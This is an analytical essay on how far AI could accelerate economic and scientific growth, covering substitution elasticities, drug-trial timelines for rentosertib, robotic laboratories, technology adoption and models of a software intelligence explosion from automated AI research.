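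Economists have often measured how easily firms replace workers with machines. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many such studies, with a preferred elasticity estimate of 0.3, and two recent papers with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these numbers as upper limits for sigma because firms can hand whole tasks over to machines when wages rise, which makes labour and capital look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

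Spending on computers also suggests a low sigma. A computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen as computing became cheaper. These data predate most of the spending on AI data centres. The share may well have risen since, but that would not refute a low sigma, because the share also rises when computers take over new tasks.

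For research, the most direct evidence is a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found bottlenecks in every field, with a sigma of about 0.5 in the median field. But they measured how results changed with the people on a team, so applying the same number when AI replaces some of those people is a guess.

The economist Benjamin Jones points out that his computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation for a large regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly that much. Similarly, AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made one step of drug design vastly more productive without speeding up the whole process much. These examples are good evidence that sigma is below 1 in research, but we can't tell from them whether it is 0.3 or 0.7.

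Jones and Tonetti also estimate what would have happened if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while their existing machines kept improving. At a sigma of 0.3, the businesses would have lost at least 87 percent of their growth up to 2023 in total factor productivity, the part of output that more labour and capital can't explain. The result suggests that extending machines to new tasks mattered far more than improving them at tasks they already did. But it isn't evidence that sigma is low, because the calculation assumes a low sigma.

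It also depends on asking ChatGPT which tasks were automated in each decade, which the two economists call a "heroic measurement". In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

### Whether past values of sigma apply to AI

Matthew Barnett got much larger gains from a similar model in a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI. He used a language model to classify tasks, estimated that people could do 34 percent of them remotely, and assumed that AI would be able to do roughly the same ones. To estimate sigma, he relied mainly on the COVID-19 pandemic, when about a third of US workers switched to remote work. The economy kept working, and he estimated that sigma was above 10. At a sigma of 10, a thousandfold increase in remote work would raise output about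 300-fold. Barnett also tried a cautious value of 0.5, and the economy still doubled in his most conservative scenario.

The pandemic is a poor test of sigma. The tasks that moved online were the easiest to move, and government spending held up the economy at the same time. Most people who worked from home were doing the same tasks as before in a different place, which doesn't show that an economy with a lot more accounting could manage with less bricklaying. The cautious value has a weak basis too, since it came from a rough guess about how shoppers trade off food against other goods.

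Even a correct estimate of sigma might not hold for a change as large as the one Barnett considered. For example, an economy might make only two products, accounts and walls, which customers regard as equally good. Each unit of accounts takes 45 minutes of remote work and 15 minutes of work in person, while each unit of walls takes 15 minutes of remote work and 45 minutes in person. People supply 34 hours of remote work and 66 hours in person, which is enough to make 100 units in total.

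As remote work increases, the economy at first switches from walls to accounts, and every extra hour adds a full unit of output. An economist who measured sigma at this stage would conclude that remote work was a perfect substitute for work in person. But after remote work has grown almost sixfold, the economy produces only accounts. Each unit still takes 15 minutes in person, so the 66 hours of in-person work allow only 264 units. Beyond that point, more remote work adds nothing, and output stays at 2.6 times its original level.

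This example makes Barnett's high estimate hard to rely on, but it doesn't prove that the true gain is small. His cautious case is more robust. With a cost share of 34 percent and a sigma of 0.5, output under the weak-link formula grows by a factor of 1.5 if the displaced workers do nothing and 2.3 if they all move into the remaining work. Most economists would consider either increase enormous.

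Estimates based on the past may instead be too low for AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that nothing about Jones and Tonetti's model is particularly "AI", and that it would have looked familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. Jones and Tonetti fit the model to decades of data in which AI hardly appears. Coey doubts that the relationships in that data would hold when AI helps scientists search the literature, combine earlier results and choose better experiments.

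### Reorganising around the scarce step

When one step limits output, it becomes expensive, so firms have a strong reason to improve it. Coey points out that the model leaves out this incentive. In its projections, new ideas make machines better at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottleneck.

History gives some support to both sides. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, so some of this effort is already in their data. But Baumol described the cost disease in 1967, and decades of high prices have not removed it from the services he described. A strong incentive to fix a bottleneck is not enough if nobody knows how. AI might change this by supplying far more research effort, if it can do the research needed to fix the bottleneck.

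Coey also suggests that AI could make people better at the tasks they keep. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, and better computers don't help with the tasks people do. In reality, a nurse with a good AI assistant might look after more patients. This could matter a lot, because improving a weak link is so valuable. At a sigma of 0.3, making everything other than cognitive work 35 percent more productive would raise output as much as having an unlimited amount of all cognitive work.

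Coey also suggests adding a growing stock of digital workers to the model, since human labour grows so slowly. Digital workers would help with a bottleneck task only if they could do it, in which case human labour would no longer limit it. The suggestion therefore amounts to assuming that AI will automate the task.

Coey admits that it is easier to propose such changes than to model them, but some economists have started to model them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough.

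### Replacing the weak link

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about Jones and Tonetti's work, argues that sigma stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots that work about as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, and expects AI to be more productive than people at whichever tasks growth requires by about 2030. On this view, people may still do tasks such as dementia care without holding back industry.

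This is mainly a disagreement about dates. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth could explode once machines can do every essential task. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that growth will speed up only when machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. Anyone who expects capable robots by 2030 can accept that argument and still expect a short delay.

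But Bayesian Investor goes too far in dismissing sigma. Bayesian Investor also expects new weak links after 2030, such as the energy supply. If energy is scarce and nothing can easily replace it, a low sigma limits output whether people or robots do the work. The limit would probably be much higher with robots, because they can build power stations, but how fast they could build them would still matter.

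### How much depends on the choice of sigma

Jones and Tonetti have changed their main value of sigma. Their January 2026 slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, used 0.5, their March draft used 0.3, and a version that Bayesian Investor was reading by July used 0.2. In the cognitive-work example, these values give gains of 50, 19 and 11 percent. All three values of sigma are plausible given the evidence, but the largest gain is more than four times the smallest.

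Uncertainty about sigma matters most when machines do nearly everything. For software, moving sigma from 0.3 to 0.75 changes output by about 5 percent. For tasks worth 95 percent of costs, the economy would be 4 times as large as today's if sigma is 0.3 and 8,000 times as large if it is 0.75. Neither number deserves much trust, since no economist has observed a change remotely that big. The formula is most useful for ruling out the common assumption that output must explode if some tasks are done infinitely well.

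Better measurements are possible, at least for research. Benjamin Jones proposes experiments that vary how much work goes into each step of a project and measure the effect on the result. The PaperBench test already divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 pieces that can be graded separately. Researchers could give some teams unlimited AI help with coding, give others more human time for planning, and compare how much each change improves the finished work. If extra coding help soon stopped improving the work, sigma would be low for that kind of research.

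## Delays that a capable machine still meets: experiments, trials, law and adoption

The weak-link formula shows how much a slow step can hold back the whole process, but not why the step is slow. Some steps are slow because they need hard thinking, which AI may soon do quickly, while others have to wait for cells to grow, patients to volunteer or a regulator to decide.

### One drug from idea to patient

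Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico Medicine found the drug with AI. One program analysed patient tissue data, scientific papers and grant applications, and ranked the protein TNIK as the best target. Another designed molecules to block it. Chemists made and tested the most promising molecules. The early versions blocked TNIK well, but liver enzymes broke them down too quickly, so the team had to improve the design.

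Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to get from a drug target to a molecule worth developing. Insilico Medicine (2026) puts the usual time for this stage at 2.5 to 4 years. The company benefits from a favorable comparison, but it doesn't claim a similar advantage in the later stages. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, quotes the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov: "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic."

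A new drug goes through three phases of human trials. Phase I mostly tests safety, often in healthy volunteers. Phase II tests for side effects and early signs of benefit in patients, and Phase III tests whether the drug works in a larger group. The early dates below come from the post *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first Phase III dose in September 2026, and all later dates are the company's plans as Proffitt reports them.

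| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and designing the molecule | 2019 to February 2021 | 18 |
| Animal studies and trials in healthy volunteers | February 2021 to April 2023 | 26 |
| Phase IIa trial in 71 patients | April 2023 to August 2024 | 16 |
| Interval before Phase III | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 |
| Enrolling 320 patients in Phase III | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 |
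| Following the last patients and analysing the results | November 2028 to December 2029 | 13 |
| Application and approval | December 2029 to September 2030 | 9 |

The total is 133 months, or about 11 years. If the software had found the molecule instantly, the other stages would still have taken more than nine and a half years, and the project would have gone only 1.16 times as fast.

Rentosertib's schedule is fairly typical. ASPE, the policy research office of the US health department, cites averages of about 95 months for the clinical phase and 31 months for the work before it. Eliminating the earlier work would therefore save about a quarter of the total time. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives a longer average of 10.5 years for successful drugs between 2011 and 2020: 2.3 years for Phase I, 3.6 for Phase II, 3.3 for Phase III and 1.3 for the regulatory process.

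### What could shorten the trials

Nobody can speed up biological processes much. Cells take time to divide, and an animal study can't finish before the animals have responded to the drug. Better reasoning can reduce the number of studies, though. Insilico Medicine makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per project, and molecules that software rules out don't need to be tested in animals.

Recruitment is the longest stage of the Phase III plan. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) reports that 47 hospitals in China will take part, so each has to enrol only about one patient every four months. AI could search medical records for people who qualify, and more money could bring in more hospitals.

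Both methods stop working when eligible patients run out, so better drug design could make recruitment harder by producing more drugs to test. Ren and colleagues cite an estimate that about 7 in 100,000 Americans develop IPF each year, or roughly 23,000 people. If AI produced 100 promising drugs for the disease and each needed a trial as large as rentosertib's, the trials would need 32,000 patients. The trials could also enrol people from other countries or people diagnosed in earlier years, but many patients don't qualify or don't want to take part.

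Combining drug trials would help by reducing the number of patients needed. Ten separate trials that each compare a drug with a placebo need 20 groups of patients, while one trial of all ten drugs with a shared placebo group needs 11. But rival companies would have to agree on the design and start at about the same time.

The follow-up is harder to shorten, because Phase III will measure how much patients' forced vital capacity (the amount of air they can blow out after a deep breath) declines over a year. In the 12-week Phase IIa trial, it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres among patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. These results are encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients in four groups and was too short to show whether the benefit would last a year.

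A good enough simulation of the human lung might answer that question without the wait, but researchers had few human results to build or check one with, because nobody had studied TNIK as a treatment target in IPF before. Simulation will probably replace trials first for drugs that closely resemble ones already tested in many people. It is least suited to replacing trials of drugs with unfamiliar mechanisms, where AI might contribute the most.

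Some of the delay has little to do with biology. A Phase I study lasts several months, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's guide *Step 3*, but the average Phase I stage lasts 2.3 years. Part of the difference is presumably time between studies, when companies raise money, plan and negotiate. For rentosertib, 25 months passed between the last Phase IIa visit and the first Phase III dose. In that time, Insilico Medicine published its results and sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange. AI could speed up the paperwork, and a richer company might start preparing for Phase III sooner, at the risk of wasting the money if Phase II failed.

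The length of a trial may also depend on the country. R&D World quotes PhRMA, the US drug industry's trade association, as saying that China completes clinical trials over 50 percent faster than the United States, though PhRMA's lobbying gives it a reason to emphasize China's lead. Rentosertib's Phase III trial is in China, and the plan still allows four years from the first dose to approval.

Regulators can shorten the process by accepting less or earlier evidence. The FDA normally expects data from two large controlled trials before a company applies to sell a drug. Under accelerated approval, it can accept an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, while the company continues to collect evidence. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs approved this way complete clinical development about three years sooner.

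The rules probably don't account for all of that difference, because regulators choose drugs that already look promising. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* found a smaller gap among drugs for rare diseases. The median development time was 7.2 years for drugs with breakthrough or fast-track status, which give a company more help from the regulator, and 8.2 years for drugs without. Adagrasib, which had both kinds of status and accelerated approval, took only 2.9 years. Trials can therefore be much shorter than usual when a drug works well and its effect appears quickly.

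Manufacturing rarely has to delay a new drug much, because a company can prepare for it during the trials. The company has to describe its manufacturing process before it tests the drug in people. To follow international guidelines, it also needs at least 12 months of data on how well stored samples keep, but it can collect these data while the trials run.

Better reasoning may help most by preventing failures. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) puts the chance that a drug entering Phase I will reach approval at 6.7 percent, so companies start trials of about 15 drugs for each one that succeeds. Phase II has the lowest success rate, at 28 percent. If AI chose targets so well that this rate doubled and nothing else changed, the same 15 drugs would yield two approvals instead of one, but each drug would take as long as before.

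### Rare procedures at the laboratory bench

In an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett judged that only six of the medical scientist's 14 tasks need abstract reasoning alone. They also had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they required reasoning alone, complex computer use or physical presence, and much of the work required more than reasoning.

These labels describe the skills a task needs but not how long it takes. A robot with perfect hands could evaluate a drug's effects, but it would still have to wait for them to appear.

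Manual work is also more varied than a list of tasks suggests. In the first year of his PhD, Andrew Carroll cycled to a supermarket, bought a fresh coconut and cracked it open in the laboratory. He was trying to watch plant cells rebuild their walls, and coconut water contains substances that help them recover. Researchers haven't identified all of these substances, and harsh processing stops them from working. Carroll also froze samples under high pressure, crossed plants by hand and measured the glow of fabric dyes. Machines can now do some of his other work at scale, such as copying genes. But he says that if machines had done all of that work at the time, he would have spent the hours saved at the microscope.

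Each of these procedures is rare, but together they make up much of laboratory work. Carroll calls them its long tail and predicts that most of them will be automated only around the time when robots can do skilled trades such as plumbing, or later. He also points out that funders find it easier to justify a huge data set than a small, odd experiment. Cheap automated experiments could therefore draw money away from procedures that still need people.

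Jason Kelly, the head of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, is more optimistic. In R&D World, he compares older laboratory automation to a subway, which follows the same route every time, and says the next step is something like a self-driving car. With AI, scientists can describe an experiment in ordinary language and a model writes the robot's instructions. Kelly sells such laboratories, so he has a stake in the forecast. But he also says that automating 40 percent of experiments would be enough for a business, which is compatible with Carroll's view of the tail.

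### What robotic laboratories have done

Robots have been running experiments of their own design for many years. King, Peter and Courtney describe Adam, a machine that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them and used the results to choose its next experiments. It started more than 100 experiments a day and took over 10,000 measurements. People only had to supply materials and remove waste. A later machine, Eve, helped show that triclosan, an ingredient in toothpaste, blocks an essential process in malaria parasites.

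Newer systems work faster and with a wider range of materials. Burger and colleagues (2020), in *A mobile robotic chemist*, used a wheeled robot that moved between ordinary laboratory instruments. It ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a catalyst mixture six times as active as the starting one. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed about 36,000 reactions for a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein without living cells by 40 percent. People still prepared and loaded the supplies. The team had also chosen a goal that instruments could score automatically, and AI is best suited to problems of that kind.

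Speed is less useful when the machine misjudges its results. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new.

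Robots also let a laboratory run many experiments at once. King and colleagues describe plans for a machine called Genesis with 10,000 miniature fermenters, compared with about ten in a traditional laboratory. Genesis would help much more with 10,000 separate questions than with a chain of ten experiments that each depend on the last result. If each experiment takes a week, the chain takes ten weeks however many fermenters the laboratory owns. Good reasoning could shorten the chain by making each experiment more informative.

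King and colleagues estimate that people occupy laboratory space for only about a quarter of the week, so a laboratory that ran day and night could do up to four times as much work in the same rooms. The obstacles to running one this way are often mundane: robotic arms are clumsy with small tubes, chemical powders stick, and devices from different makers don't work together easily.

AI might remove such obstacles by designing and building better equipment. Erdil and Barnett expect that even after AI can do all research, it will speed up science mainly by automating other work, such as building the infrastructure that experiments rely on. If they are right, much of the speedup in science will have to wait until manufacturing and construction are faster.

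### From a working machine to common use

Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, though the share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau survey figures cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). US output per hour was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026). That is close to the average of about 1.9 percent a year that Epoch AI gives for 1988 to 2022. These figures rule out a large acceleration in productivity so far, although they can't show how fast it would have grown without AI.

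In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is likely to change the economy slowly. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from diffusion, the gradual spread of those products through the economy. In their view, diffusion can go only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change, which usually takes decades. For example, factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers.

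Checking that a system is safe adds a further delay. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. After failures like this, hospitals and regulators have good reason to ask for evidence from real patients, which takes time to gather.

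The essayist Gwern, in *‘tech economics’ directory*, also blames slow productivity growth on organisations. Existing companies use people as their "basic building block", so they must redesign their work before they can take full advantage of AI. But Gwern argues that technology keeps improving while companies put off the redesign, and that a crisis can then cause a sudden jump in adoption. If so, slow adoption today is weak evidence that adoption will stay slow.

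The growth of chatbots is the best evidence that AI can spread quickly. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users, less than four years after ChatGPT came out. Most of these people already had the equipment they needed, unlike a factory owner who wanted electric motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered an earlier version of this argument by citing survey findings that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Use has grown since then, but most of it is still occasional. Gallup (November 2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that 16 percent of US employees use AI at work every day. Even if a billion people have tried a chatbot, companies may not have changed who makes their decisions.

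New companies may adopt AI sooner than old ones, because a firm founded around AI has no old routines to redesign. AI could also do some of the redesigning at existing firms. That would undermine much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about organisations, but agents would have to manage long projects better than they have so far. AI redesigning firms' routines would have less effect on the limits set by safety rules.

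### Oversight that loosens with experience

A pilot in Utah shows how safety rules can adapt. Since October 2026, the state has let an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

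Because the stages depend on the number of patients, a popular service could pass through them in weeks. If the rule instead required two years of supervision, having more patients would not shorten the wait.

The number of patients needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. If no serious error occurs among n patients, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. After 100 patients the limit is 3 percent, and after 500 it is 0.6 percent, which may be acceptable for acne cream. If even one fatal error in 10,000 patients would be too many, the rule requires about 30,000 patients without such an error. The rule also works only if mistakes show up soon after treatment, so it couldn't replace a year of follow-up for a slow disease such as IPF.

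### Which delays can be shortened, and how

Many delays have more than one cause, so the table sorts them by what would help most. For example, a better simulation could make an early sign of benefit more convincing, but a regulator would still have to accept that sign in place of a year's follow-up.

| What can shorten the delay | Delay | How |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligence | Finding a target and designing a molecule | AI rejects poor candidates before anyone makes them |
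| More intelligence | Trials of drugs that don't work | Companies choose better targets and doses |
| More intelligence | Long chains of experiments | Each experiment answers a more useful question |
| More money | Recruiting patients | More hospitals take part, until eligible patients run out |
| More money | Idle laboratories | Robots work at night and run experiments in parallel |
| More money | Intervals between trials | Companies prepare for the next trial before the last one ends |
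| A legal or social decision | A year or more of follow-up | Regulators accept an earlier sign of benefit |
| A legal or social decision | A doctor's approval of every prescription | The state loosens oversight as evidence accumulates |
| A legal or social decision | Work routines built around people | Managers and staff agree to let AI take over decisions |

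## Whether automated AI research would shorten the wait

AI research avoids most of the delays in developing a new drug. Nobody has to recruit patients, experiments rarely need a regulator's permission, and a company can use a better algorithm as soon as it finds one. If machines could do all of this research, they might improve themselves quickly and take over the rest of the economy's tasks much sooner. But by current estimates, this self-improvement is close to the threshold between speeding up and slowing down, and even if it succeeded completely, a lot of physical work would remain.

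### How the loop works

The software feedback loop runs on a fixed number of computer chips:

1. Run as many automated AI researchers as the chips can support.
2. Let them search for better algorithms.
3. Use the better algorithms to run more researchers on the same chips, then return to step 2.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson leave out new chips to examine whether better software alone could sustain the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In practice, companies would keep buying chips, which would help the loop.

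Each round supplies more researchers, but it also uses up the easiest ideas. Eth and Davidson measure the balance with r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Rounds get shorter if r is above 1, because each doubling of total effort then more than doubles efficiency, and longer if r is below 1.

The example starts with one automated researcher that writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. After that, each doubling takes either 1.5 times as many papers as the one before (an r of about 1.7) or 3 times as many (an r of about 0.6).

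| Round | Researchers | Papers needed (r = 1.7) | Months | Papers needed (r = 0.6) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 18 | 4.5 |

With the higher r, each round takes three quarters as long as the last, so any number of rounds fits into eight months. Efficiency can't become infinite on real chips, so r would have to fall at some point. Eth and Davidson see no reason for the limit to lie just above the abilities of the first automated researchers. Many writers call this kind of runaway acceleration an intelligence explosion.

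A loop with an r below 1 can still improve software quickly for a while, even though each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the one before. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software becomes about 30 times as efficient within ten months.

### The size of the automated workforce

The loop could start with a very large workforce. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate its size from the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a company's chips can produce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers,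 while the leading AI companies employ only thousands. The estimate could be up to ten times too high or too low.

Chan and colleagues also expect that, at today's pace of efficiency improvements, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the US took seven decades to grow that much. They cite the price of running a model of fixed ability, which has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. At those rates, a hundredfold gain would take between eight months and two years. But part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an estimate of 3.2-fold a year that excludes hardware gains. At that rate, a hundredfold gain would take about four years.

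Running many copies of an AI agent may also speed up research less than expected. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Millions of copies that shared the poor research judgement of today's agents might all give up on the same good idea.

Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could slow the loop: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take a long time however many researchers there are.

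### Diminishing returns

Economists can estimate r from human research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Across algorithms, the median efficiency gain on large problems was 28 percent a year, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year. That would make r about 4, but Eth and Davidson put little trust in this figure and give more weight to Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition, which is 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

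Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these estimates leave out. Improvements to a model after its initial training might double r, and so might entirely new abilities, which raises the range to about 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because the loop runs on a fixed supply of chips, whereas computing power was growing rapidly at the time of the image-recognition data. The adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the final range includes both outcomes. Eth and Davidson call an explosion "at least decently likely" if nobody acts to prevent it.

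Fixed chips might lower r by more than has been allowed for. Tadepalli reports that Gundlach and colleagues retrained old types of model with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all but a 2.6-fold gain came from changes whose benefits depend on scale. If chips had stopped improving in 2012, researchers might have found few of these changes useful.

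Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful explanation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Researchers may have concentrated on algorithms that need many chips because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that need fewer. Nobody has tested this, because computing power has never stopped growing for long enough.

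If diminishing returns were the only thing slowing automated AI research, progress could accelerate very quickly. Chan and colleagues average three estimates and get an r of about 1.4, which means each doubling of efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

This calculation implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which seems too high because people working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the pace and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. But the calculation also starts from today's pace, which a workforce of millions would probably raise immediately.

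### Computing power for experiments

The discussion so far has assumed that research effort is the only input. But AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing power for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments.

Writing for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett argue that a shortage of chips for experiments would stop the loop before software efficiency had risen tenfold. Their result uses a sigma of 0.7 borrowed from US manufacturing. The weak-link formula helps explain it. If researchers and experiments each account for half the cost of research, then at that sigma even an unlimited supply of researchers would make research only 2^(0.7/0.3), or about 5, times as fast. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, so progress would eventually slow.

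The loop accelerates only while

r × s > 1

where s is the researchers' share of research costs. It is also the percentage by which research speeds up when there are 1 percent more researchers. As researchers become plentiful and experiments stay scarce, s falls. If r is 3 and s starts at one half, the product is 1.5 and the loop accelerates. By the time software efficiency has risen fivefold, s is down to one third and the acceleration is over. With an r of 4, the acceleration lasts until efficiency has risen 13-fold. With an r of 2 or less, it never starts. Erdil and Barnett's limit therefore holds for most plausible values of r, as long as sigma really is 0.7.

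Small changes in sigma make a large difference. Davidson's reply, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculates that with a sigma of about 0.83, unlimited AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If sigma were 1 or more, the speedup would have no ceiling. Erdil and Barnett accept that AI research might be such a case, but think it unlikely. They note that of the software fields they examined, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, at three to four times a year each. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how easily good reasoning could replace them.

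A better algorithm can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If each needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many. The number of experiments would then grow with the number of researchers, and the shortage would disappear. But this works only if the experiments stay the same size. If researchers can learn what works in the best models only by testing it on models nearly as large, each experiment has to grow along with the models, which cancels the reduction in computing power.

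In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to settle the question by fitting two different models to the same data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. According to Chan and colleagues, the data suggest that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

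Small experiments can be informative. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated researchers could also save chip time by finding bugs before an experiment starts and stopping it as soon as the answer is clear. But the loop depends on new methods, and finding out whether a new method will work at all is harder than predicting how well a known one will scale.

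Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress. In much of AI research, as in mathematics, models can learn from automatic checks, so a data shortage may matter less for automating AI research than for automating fields such as biology.

The last friction is the length of training runs. A large run can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't shorten it. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. Long runs would then delay an explosion but not prevent it, as long as efficiency kept improving.

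### While people still do some of the research

Eth and Davidson start their analysis at the point where AI can do every task in AI research. That point may be some way off, but AI's share of the work is growing quickly. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. Two of the 2026 papers examine whether AI-driven improvement of AI could sustain itself while people are still involved in the research.

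Cunningham and colleagues describe the loop in three steps, in which more capable AI makes research more productive, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make AI more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. The next tripling will come as quickly only if those 7 points make research about three times as productive, which requires a gain of roughly 15 percent with each point.

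The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold productivity gain, or about 9 percent per point. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high. A twofold gain would be only about 4 percent per point.

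They also think the gain per point is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so the company evidently finds these agents useful. But research effort may therefore now be growing faster than the threefold a year assumed in the calculation. If algorithms are not improving faster to match, each unit of effort is producing less, and the 15 percent threshold is too low.

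An acceleration could also be short. Suppose that training a model involves two procedures that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that procedure to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call a short acceleration like this a growth spurt and expect it where results are easy to check, such as in making a trained model run faster.

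Tadepalli splits the condition for a self-sustaining loop into two parts, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks faster, but research is still held up by the tasks that people do. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, so each task gets less. For the loop to sustain itself, both must improve fast enough that the returns to each are above 1.

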